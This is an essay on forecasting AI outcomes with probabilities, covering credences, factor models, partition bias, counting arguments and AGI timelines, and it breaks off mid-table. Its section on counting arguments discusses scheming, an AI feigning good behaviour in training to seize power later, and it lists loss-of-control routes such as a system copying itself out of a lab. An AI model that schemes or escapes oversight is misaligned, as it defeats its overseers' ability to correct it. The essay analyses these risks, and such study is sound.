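# How to assign credences over long-run outcomes of AI development

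## Credences, factors and outcomes: the basic ideas

Forecasts of the long-run outcome of AI development assign probabilities to the ways the technology could turn out. For example, people might keep or lose control of the systems they build, and power might end up concentrated among a few actors or shared by many. Some forecasters name a number for the outcome they care about. A more careful procedure is to split the future into narrower questions, such as how fast AI capabilities will grow or how hard alignment (getting advanced systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) will be, then assign a probability to each answer and combine the results. In public debate, the result usually appears as a single figure called "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that prominent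 researchers' estimates range from effectively zero to 99%.

### What a credence is, and which rules bind it

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. To use an example from Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who is 20% confident that they switched off the gas before leaving the house has a credence of 0.2 that they did. Credences depend on the person and their evidence, so two people can hold different credences in the same event and both report them accurately.

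Most philosophers who work with credences hold that they should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these rules for a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. No credence is negative, the credences add up to 1, and the credence in any broader claim equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim is true.

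The best-known argument for these rules is based on betting, and the same entry gives a short numerical version. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.75 that an international treaty on AI will enter into force by 2035, and a credence of 0.30 that it will not. If her credences guide her actions, she should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the treaty enters into force by then, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose $5. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her two credences had added up to 1, nobody could have made a Dutch book from these bets at her prices.

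She could decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concedes this, and adds that a bookmaker could just as well reverse the bets and hand her a sure gain. The $5 loss is better understood as a symptom of inconsistency, since the two tickets together are worth $100 for certain, but she values them at $105 because they came to her separately. Other arguments don't involve money. The philosopher James Joyce showed that anyone whose credences break the rules could have held different ones that obey the rules and are closer to the truth however the world turns out. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions an earlier result by Richard Cox, who derived the same rules from a few qualitative assumptions about plausibility. Some cases hardly need an argument. Pettigrew points out that nobody should be more confident of a sea-level rise of over two metres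 in the next century than of a rise of over one metre, since the first implies the second.

The rules of probability constrain how credences relate to one another but leave their starting values open. A forecaster with credence 0.01 that humans lose control of AI and 0.99 that they keep it satisfies the rules, and so does a forecaster with the two numbers swapped. Only evidence and judgement can make one of these forecasters more reasonable than the other.

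### Why there is no frequency to consult

The long-run outcome of AI development will happen only once, and there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI. Many other questions do have a record of similar cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, and could correct it using the next year's deaths. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), compares Graunt's figure with present-day estimates of AI catastrophe.

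On a strict frequency view, probability is the proportion of cases in which something happens, so a one-off event has a probability of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats this "problem of the single case" as a serious objection, because it seems natural to give probabilities between 0 and 1 to unrepeatable events such as the 2020 US presidential election. Probabilities for the long-run outcome of AI therefore have to be credences, which express how confident someone is on the evidence rather than an observed proportion.

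The Cosmos Institute essay more harshly concludes that a figure no observation can correct reflects only the speaker's state of mind. Before borrowing a frequency from elsewhere, it argues, a forecaster must decide whether an AI catastrophe counts as a new technology going wrong, a species-level disaster, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. Asking people with good forecasting records does not help either, according to the essay, because they earned those records on short-range questions with many precedents. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, comes close to agreeing. He has himself given 10–20%, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* he calls such numbers a wild guess and a "gut feeling".

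The essay's point about borrowed frequencies seems right, and it should lower anyone's trust in a probability stated on its own, but its conclusion goes too far. The essay praises researchers who formed strong expectations about how AI performance would grow with scale and then saw them tested. When forecasters break the future into smaller questions, some are of this kind. We will see how fast capabilities grow and whether states coordinate before we see the final outcome, so forecasts about them can be checked publicly. Forecasts of the last step, from those conditions to the final outcome, will never have a track record. A forecast built from parts can therefore be partly tested against evidence, with some parts easier to test than others.

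### Factors, full outcomes and broad outcomes

A factor is one uncertain question about the future with a fixed list of answers. The answers must exclude one another and leave no gap, so that exactly one of them turns out true. A small illustrative model, the five-factor example, has five such questions with two answers each:

| Factor | What it asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | How quickly do AI systems improve? | fast / slow |
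| Alignment | How difficult is it to make advanced systems pursue the intended aims? | hard / easy |
| Power | Do a few actors hold most of the power that AI confers, or do many share it? | concentrated / dispersed |
| International coordination | How well do states act together on AI? | weak / strong |
| Human control | Can people still correct or shut down the most capable systems? | lost / kept |

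Words like "fast" and "hard" are placeholders. Anyone using the model seriously would have to specify a threshold for fast growth, and forecasters who choose different thresholds are assigning credences to different claims.

A full outcome gives one answer for every factor, for example fast growth, hard alignment, concentrated power, weak coordination and loss of control. Five factors with two possible answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 full outcomes. They are full only relative to the model, because each one fits many possible futures that differ in details the model leaves out.

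A broad outcome is a set of full outcomes that share some feature. "Humans lose control" is one. Its fifth answer is fixed at "lost" and the other four factors can each take two values, so it contains 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 32 full outcomes. Some of these differ greatly from each other. In one, alignment is easy, states coordinate strongly, many actors share power, and people still lose control. A narrower description covers fewer outcomes, so "humans lose control and alignment is hard" covers eight.

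By the third rule above, the probability of a broad outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its members. A forecaster may think some members far more likely than others, so a broad outcome with 16 of the 32 possibilities as members need not have a probability of one half.

### Joint and conditional probability, and the chain rule

Combining factors involves three kinds of probability. A stands for fast capability growth, B for hard alignment and C for loss of human control.

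- The marginal probability of an answer, P(A), is its probability whatever the other factors turn out to be.
- The joint probability, P(A and B and C), is the probability that all the listed answers hold together. Each of the 32 full outcomes has a joint probability of five answers.
- The conditional probability, P(B given A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A holds. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), as long as P(A) is above zero.

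Multiply both sides of that last definition by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same once more for the third answer gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds however the factors influence one another. The right-hand side is P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)], and the intermediate terms cancel to leave the left-hand side. The rule also holds for any number of answers in any order, so a forecaster can start with loss of control and work backwards if she finds those conditional probabilities easier to judge.

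The product of the marginals, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), can differ from the joint probability. The two are equal when the factors are independent, meaning that learning the answers to some factors doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Then P(B given A) equals P(B) and P(C given A and B) equals P(C), so the chain rule reduces to multiplying the marginals.

The product of several conditions' marginal probabilities can be far from the probability that they all hold. For a single throw of a fair die, let A be "the number is odd", B "the number is below four" and C "the number is one". The marginals are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/6, and their product is 1/24. But all three conditions hold exactly when the die lands on one, which has probability 1/6. The chain rule gives the correct probability. Half of all throws are odd, two of the three odd numbers are below four, and one of those two is the number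 one, so the result is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The product of marginals is too low by a factor of four because each condition makes the next more likely. When conditions make each other less likely, the product is too high.

Three or more factors can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, any two of the events "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two match" are independent. But all three occur together with probability 1/4, whereas multiplying their individual probabilities gives 1/8. Independence in the five-factor example therefore has to mean that no combination of answers to some factors changes the probabilities of the rest.

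People assume independence partly to save work. The marginal probabilities of five yes-or-no factors are then enough to calculate the probabilities of all 32 full outcomes, whereas a forecaster who doesn't assume independence needs 31 separate numbers (the last follows because the probabilities must sum to 1). People can also assume independence without noticing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by multiplying a long series of conditional probabilities, and warns that people who use this method can mistakenly put in unconditional ones. Its own estimate of the chance of building chip factories and power plants far faster than today is substantially lower when the question is considered alone than when the earlier steps have already succeeded.

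### What a well-posed question must fix

All of this presupposes that people know which event the number is about. With p(doom) they often do not.

People use "doom" to mean different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the term generally includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* separates AI takeover, human extinction, extinction because of a takeover, and the loss of all value. If AI systems ran the world and people lived on under them, humans would have lost control without going extinct. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small to tell us much about wider opinion, but it shows that people who use the word disagree about a central case. A figure for p(doom) therefore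 can't be treated as a credence that humans lose control unless the person giving it says that this is what it means.

The definition of an event should also include its cause. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, specifies in his opening paragraph that he means extinction by AI, not extinction in general. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives an example of how the estimates can differ. In a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by the same year at 8.5%.

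A forecast also needs a deadline. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock required forecasters to give both an objective measure and a date. The date is easily lost when a forecast is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him accurately but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The date can greatly change the probability of the same outcome. In the project Harford describes, the ceiling for a billion deaths from AI is 0.5% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also gives a probability of "more than 10%", but for existential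 catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His estimate covers decades more than Hubinger's and includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

The last thing to fix is whether the probability is conditional on advanced AI being built. If the catastrophe in question cannot happen without such AI, the chain rule gives

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(advanced AI by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given advanced AI by the date)

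Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters both put the conditional probability for 2050 at 0.5, but one has a credence of 0.9 that advanced AI arrives by then and the other 0.2. They agree about how dangerous the technology would be, but their unconditional figures of 0.45 and 0.10 make one look like an alarmist and the other like a moderate. "Advanced AI" also needs a definition because, as Field notes, expert survey answers change with the definition of AGI.

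A total probability alone doesn't show where such disagreements lie. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) break the total into four component probabilities and report that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate the components.

The five-factor example requires the same three choices. Its question about control is whether, if people build advanced AI, they will by 2100 have lost the ability to correct or shut down the most capable systems. The other four factors use the same condition and date.

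## Dividing the future into factors and giving each a first number

Before forecasters can assign probabilities, they have to decide which questions to ask and which answers to allow. Two people with the same evidence can end up with very different probabilities because they divided the future differently.

### What a usable division needs

The outcomes in a list that looks complete often overlap or leave a gap. Suppose a forecaster divides the long-run future into "AI takes over", "people misuse AI" and "progress continues". If a dictator uses AI to seize power and then loses that power to the AI, the first two outcomes both happen, and adding their probabilities counts that future twice. If a war ends AI research for a century, none of the three happens.

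The power factor in the five-factor example also has a gap. If the "actors" in its question are people and organisations, neither "concentrated" nor "dispersed" fits a future in which AI systems themselves hold power. One fix is to add a third answer, "something else". This raises the number of full outcomes from 32 to 48, and adding it to all five factors would raise the number to 243. A simpler fix is to reword the answers as "concentrated in a few human hands" and "not", which together cover every case. This keeps the number of outcomes at 32, but "not" makes most people think of ordinary cases, so the strange ones are easy to overlook.

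A forecaster also has to be able to judge each factor before the outcome occurs. If "hard alignment" means an alignment problem that ends in loss of control, the alignment factor repeats the control question. Defining difficulty by the effort required works better. For example, alignment might count as hard if making a system reliably pursue the intended aims would delay its release by more than two years, which researchers can estimate from their current work.

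### Equal probabilities depend on the division

The easiest way to get numbers is to treat every answer as equally likely. This follows the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal credence. If the answers are "doom" and "not doom", doom gets 1/2. If the forecaster splits "not doom" into three answers (people flourish alongside advanced AI, AI development stalls, or AI turns out to be an ordinary technology), doom gets 1/4. If the forecaster instead splits "doom" into extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and leaves "not doom" whole, doom gets 3/4. The credence changes even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI. Someone who gives equal credence to every possible number of people alive in 2100, from zero to ten billion, will even conclude that extinction is practically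 impossible.

The five-factor example has the same problem. If its 32 full outcomes are equally likely, loss of control has a probability of 16/32, or one half. If the control factor had three answers (kept, partly lost, wholly lost), there would be 48 full outcomes, and "wholly lost" would have a probability of 16/48, or one third.

Dice and coins make the principle of indifference look more reliable than it is. Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. Even for a die, applying the principle to the angle at which it comes to rest would predict that it often balances on a corner.

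Continuous quantities have no single finest division on which everybody could agree. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a short online essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

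- Pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle. The chord is longer if the second endpoint falls on the third of the circle opposite the first, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

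Each method is "random" and each spreads probability evenly over something. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how the chord gets drawn.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, has proposed a restriction that removes some of these conflicts. He argues that if one variable explains another, indifference should apply only to the explanatory variable. In the five-factor example, this might permit equal probabilities for the difficulty of alignment but not for human control, which that difficulty partly explains. The restriction helps only to the extent that people agree about which variables explain which, and they often disagree about that.

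### How the listed answers change people's judgements

People drift towards equal probabilities, though few forecasters would defend them openly. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, by Fox and Clemen, found that assessed probabilities lean towards an even spread over whichever events the analyst lists, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know.

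An experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003 shows that the wording of a question can change the probability people give. The question "What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day ..." suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. "What is the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday?" suggests seven. Across three questions of this type, 49% of answers to the many-way wording matched the equal share exactly (1/7 for the weather question), against 19% for the two-way wording. The effect remained when participants had some evidence. When they read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances, the median was 0.40 with the two-way wording and 0.23 with the many-way wording.

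The original groups were small, some with only about 20 people. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and called the replication mostly successful. They found the effect again, though weaker, for the job candidate and for most of the other probability questions. They found no consistent support for it on one of the original questions or in a task where people chose between bets. So partition dependence is probably real, but the 2003 figures probably overstate it.

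A simple model shows what it could do to a forecast. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence alone would lead a forecaster to 0.10 for doom, and that she gives the evidence a weight of 0.7 and the equal share a weight of 0.3. Her answers under two divisions are

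"doom or not": 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.22

doom and three other outcomes: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.145

Anyone who has both answers can recover the weight and the 0.10. The answers differ by 0.075 and the equal shares differ by 0.25, so the weight is 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.3, and the 0.10 follows from it. This correction assumes that the weight is the same under both divisions. It would also be better to give each division to a separate group, since a person who sees both will remember her first answer.

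A related bias appears when a category stays the same but its description gets longer. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), reported that spelling out what a hypothesis includes ("unpacking" it) raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. Professional experience doesn't seem to remove this bias. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large accounting firms assessed a client, and splitting one hypothesis into an equivalent set of four more than doubled its perceived likelihood. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a survey in which people assigned probabilities to competing diagnoses in three medical cases. The totals exceeded 100% in every case, and the excess was larger when the list broke "other" into specific conditions.

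The bias runs the other way for a residual answer such as "something else". Brenner and Koehler (1999) explain in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that, according to support theory, people see less support for several alternatives when these are packed into one leftover category. A forecaster who adds such an answer to a factor will therefore tend to give it too little probability. She can check her number by naming three or four things the answer might include and asking whether the number still seems right.

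*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers an explanation of why long lists add up to too much. In this model, people imagine N cases, count how many contain the event, and then pull the result towards one half, as though they had seen α extra cases with the event and α without it. If M answers cover every case, their judged probabilities sum on average to

1 + (M − 2) × α / (N + 2α)

The excess is zero with two answers, which matches the average experimental result, and it grows with each further answer. If N is 18 and α is 1, every answer beyond the second adds 0.05, so a forecaster who judged the 32 full outcomes one at a time would reach a total of 2.5. This favours judging two-answer factors and calculating the full outcomes from them. But two probabilities that sum to 1 can still both be wrong, since the same pull toward 0.5 turns 0.02 and 0.98 into 0.068 and 0.932.

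Adding detail can also lower people's probability estimates. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines cases where people judge an outcome less likely after learning of several routes to it and the probability of each. A small group who gave very low answers accounted for at least part of the effect, and helping people understand the figures reduced it. Describing routes without numbers seems to make an outcome more plausible, while giving each route a small probability can make the total look small.

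People on both sides of the AI debate unpack outcomes into specific scenarios. A list of ways to lose control (a system copies itself out of a laboratory, companies hand over decisions bit by bit, a faction stages a coup with AI and can't control the AI afterwards) makes loss of control feel more likely than the phrase alone does. In *My AI Opinions*, a list of his forecasts, the blogger Scott Alexander unpacks success instead. He takes comfort from being able to think of many stories in which people succeed, since misalignment would persist only if none of them came true. That argument may be sound, but listing ways to succeed lowers the judged probability of failure whether or not it is, so a forecaster should unpack both sides to about the same depth.

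### The dispute over counting arguments

The principle of indifference is most controversial in arguments about what goals AI systems will have. The general form of a counting argument is that training could produce a system with any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with human interests. The conclusion is that, unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise, training will produce a system with bad goals.

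The best-known counting argument is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training because this will help it gain power later. A schemer can score well in training with almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour serves them all, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith set out this argument in a report on scheming but relied more on what he calls a hazy version. In that version, there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

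Belrose and Pope reject both versions by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary training. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each pair, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible answer tables. Nearly all the tables that get the 992 examples right are wrong almost everywhere else. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new sums, but real networks trained on this problem do generalise. Networks that fail on new data are also possible. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training reaches.

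Belrose and Pope infer that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data, and that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce. They also anticipate a defence based on Huemer's restriction. If an AI system had a separate component for its goal, and that goal explained its behaviour, one might be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over behaviour. They answer that networks trained as a whole are unlikely to contain such a component, and that when people describe a system's goals, they are mostly summarising patterns in what it does.

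Evan Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody should count programs, because those are what training selects. If data points lie on a line, there may be more ways to memorise them than there are lines through them, but a vast number of programs compute the same line, because most of their code can be anything. As an example with invented numbers, suppose every program has 100 bits. If the rule for the line fixes 20 of them, the other 80 are free and 2^80 programs compute the line. If storing the points one by one fixes 90 bits, only 2^10 programs do that. Programs that compute the line then outnumber programs that store the points by 2^70 to 1. A count over programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, as they do.

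Another commenter under the essay argues that the same count still favours bad goals, provided the system can already plan over long periods and knows that it is in training. Such a system has a reason to produce the right answers whatever its goal, so the training data can't separate good goals from bad ones, and a program that specifies human-friendly goals has fewer free bits than one that leaves its goal to chance. The commenter accepts that counting adds almost nothing if systems lack these abilities. The argument therefore supports, at most, a probability of bad goals conditional on the system being capable of strategic deception.

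A critic in the same exchange questions whether counting still adds anything once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but that is no reason to doubt that the bias is close to 0.6. The critic also cites Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge. The system learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed the problem, although countless other rules would still have fitted those rounds.

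A count of possibilities gives a probability only when combined with a measure, a rule that says how much probability each possibility carries. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* concludes that forecasters should study the process that selects AI systems instead of the space it selects from. As an analogy, it suggests that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A commenter objects that nobody can do without a measure, and that friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable measure unless somebody builds in a preference for them. The commenter adds that a person who would accept a bet that pays them a billion dollars if humanity survives advanced AI, and costs them one cent if it doesn't, has revealed something about their probabilities even if they deny having any. The author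 replies that the claim about almost any reasonable measure is itself a counting argument, applied to measures. He concedes that he has implied probabilities, but says he would refuse most bets near even odds.

Both points can be right. Any credence about what training will produce assumes some measure over the possible results, and counting goals is a poor way to choose that measure. A forecaster can treat the measure itself as uncertain. Suppose she gives 0.5 to the view that training leaves a system's goal more or less to chance, and 0.5 to the view that training mostly passes on what its examples show. If the probability of a bad goal is 0.99 on the first view and 0.05 on the second, her total is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.52. Changing 0.99 to 0.999999 barely changes the total, but lowering the weight on the first view from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.14. However many possible goals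 are bad, the total depends mainly on the weight given to the first view, which only evidence about training can set.

Carlsmith makes a similar point in a reply to Belrose and Pope. He writes that even if counting were enough to worry someone who knew nothing about which solutions training favours, direct evidence that training disfavours schemers could make them quite unlikely. In a separate comment, he notes that counting leaves out the path training takes, which other arguments for scheming include. For instance, a system might acquire a long-term goal early on and start to scheme only once it understands its situation.

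Belrose and Pope also need that sort of evidence for their final estimate, a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming emerges spontaneously. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't by itself justify a very low one. They briefly give some reasons of their own, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Alexander accepts the premise that human-like values are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but still gives only a 20% probability that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. His reasons are that current language models seem surprisingly friendly, and that experiments suggest training a model to be "good" in some respects can make it good in others too.

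### A first number from a reference class

For some factors, a forecaster can start more systematically, with a reference class, which is a group of past cases similar to the one in question. The frequency of the outcome in that class gives a first number, which the forecaster then adjusts. This is harder for advanced AI because nobody had built such a system when the forecasts began, so the class has to be drawn from other kinds of cases.

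The most detailed attempt, Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows every step. In this report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually taken as the start of the field, and who has since heard only how much effort went into AI research and that it hasn't yet produced AGI. He then asked what probability that person should assign.

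He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of N days. The plain frequency gives certainty after one sunrise. Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and gives (N + 1) / (N + 2). For AGI every year so far is a failure, so after N failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (N + 2). The years 1956 to 2020 make 65 failures, which gives 1/67 for 2021. (Davidson counts 64, and the rounded results are the same.) The chance of no AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is

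66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82 = 66/82 = 0.80

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this much too high because the rule starts at a probability of 1/2 before any failures. By that rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% confidence, and within ten years with 91%. He kept the method but changed the imaginary observations, which he described with two inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting value. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the estimate to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

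A first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success amount to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Adding 65 real failures gives a chance of 1/365 for the next year, and the probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380 = (299 + 65) / (299 + 65 + 16) = 0.958

So the probability of AGI by then is about 4%. The table gives the probability for other starting values, each with one virtual success. The first row is Laplace's rule.

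| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 65 failures | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/67 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/115 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/165 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/365 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1065 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3065 | 0.5% |

Davidson used reference classes to choose the values in the first column. He looked at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and at inventions that transformed work and society. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) also lists the time taken to resolve notable mathematical conjectures. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thought anything outside 1/3000 to 1/50 hard to justify. The Cosmos Institute's complaint about borrowed frequencies applies here, and Davidson largely concedes it. He calls the choice of classes highly subjective and says that other people would get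 other results. The table also supports one of his less obvious conclusions, that anyone who in 2021 gave AGI by 2036 a very low probability on this model must have thought it extremely hard from the beginning. Sixty-five years of failure cut a starting value of 1/2 to 1/67 but reduce 1/300 only to 1/365, so the failures alone could not have produced such a low probability.

Applying the rule also requires deciding what counts as one attempt. Davidson tried replacing calendar years with percentage increases in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Because both were growing fast, the years to 2036 would contain many more attempts, and the central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, which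 gave about 8% overall, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

### Arrival-date forecasts in 2026, and the definition behind them

Forecasters in 2026 rely much more on what AI systems can already do. Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which implies a probability above 50% by 2036, compared with Davidson's 8%. He argues that AI already has enough raw ability for most knowledge work and mainly lacks reliability and the ability to work on its own over long tasks. He extrapolates from measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. He thinks AGI could come earlier than this trend implies if AI speeds up AI research, an effect he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could delay it.

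Davidson deliberately left this kind of evidence out of his rule because he meant the rule as a prior for others to update. At the start of 2026 there had been 70 failed years and 11 remained, so the calendar-year version gives 1 − (299 + 70) / (299 + 70 + 11), or about 3%. Five years of rapid progress in AI enter the calculation only as five more failures, and the estimate falls.

The two forecasts also concern different events. Alexander's AGI is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is less demanding than Davidson's "virtually any cognitive task". Alexander then estimates how much longer several stricter milestones would take:

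| Milestone | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year of AGI | 4 years of AGI |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years of AGI | 10 years of AGI |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years of AGI | 10 years of AGI |

The date in a headline such as "50% by 2034" could therefore move by several years or more without any change in his beliefs, if somebody else attached the headline to one of these milestones. Davidson's method would give almost the same forecast for each of them. Epoch AI lists this insensitivity to small changes in the definition of AGI among the method's weaknesses. All of these milestones had gone unmet in every year since 1956, so they have the same count of failures in the formula, and only a different first-trial probability could give them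 different forecasts.

The definition matters again when an arrival date goes into a longer calculation. Suppose a forecaster believes that if people build AI smarter than the top human geniuses by 2034, there is a 0.5 chance that they lose control of it. Alexander gives a probability of 0.5 for 2034, but for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His probability for genius-level AI by 2034 is roughly 0.25, if we interpolate linearly between his percentages and assume that the wait between AGI and genius-level AI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. The chance that people build genius-level AI by 2034 and lose control of it is then about 0.125. Using his 0.5 instead would double the result to 0.25.

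## What multiplying independent factors implies for a fully specified future

The quickest way for a forecaster to combine the probabilities assigned to each factor is to use a product prior, which treats the factors as independent and multiplies their marginal probabilities. This puts an upper limit on how confident anyone can be in a complete story about the future. The limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies equally to all such stories, whether they end well or badly. It does not apply to broader claims, such as that humans will lose control.

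### The ceiling and the floor

Under a product prior, the probability of a full outcome is

P(full outcome) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the marginal probability of its answer to the first factor, p₂ that of its answer to the second, and so on. Let m₁ be the probability of the likeliest answer to the first factor, m₂ that of the likeliest answer to the second, and so on. No p can exceed the m for the same factor, so

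P(any full outcome) ≤ m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The future that gives the likeliest answer to every question reaches this ceiling exactly.

If a forecaster gives no answer a probability above 0.9, the probability of any fully specified future is at most 0.9^5 = 0.59 for five independent factors, 0.9^10 = 0.35 for ten and 0.9^20 = 0.12 for twenty. Someone who is 90% sure of each of twenty answers must therefore think it 88% likely that at least one is wrong. These beliefs are consistent, since a person who is right 90% of the time should expect about two mistakes in twenty answers.

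By the same reasoning, no full outcome can have a lower probability than the product of each factor's smallest marginal probability. If every answer in the five-factor example gets at least 0.1, no full outcome falls below 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. A forecaster who gives one of the 32 futures a one-in-a-million chance must have given at least one of its answers a probability of about 0.063 or less, because 0.063^5 is about one in a million. People who dismiss a detailed future as practically impossible should therefore be able to name at least one answer they find very unlikely.

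### What confidence in a complete story requires

If a forecaster has credence c in a full outcome with n independent factors, the marginal probabilities of that outcome's answers on each factor must have a geometric mean (the nth root of their product) of c^(1/n). The table shows how high this mean must be.

| Credence in the full outcome | 5 factors | 10 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
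| 0.1 | 0.631 | 0.794 | 0.891 |
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
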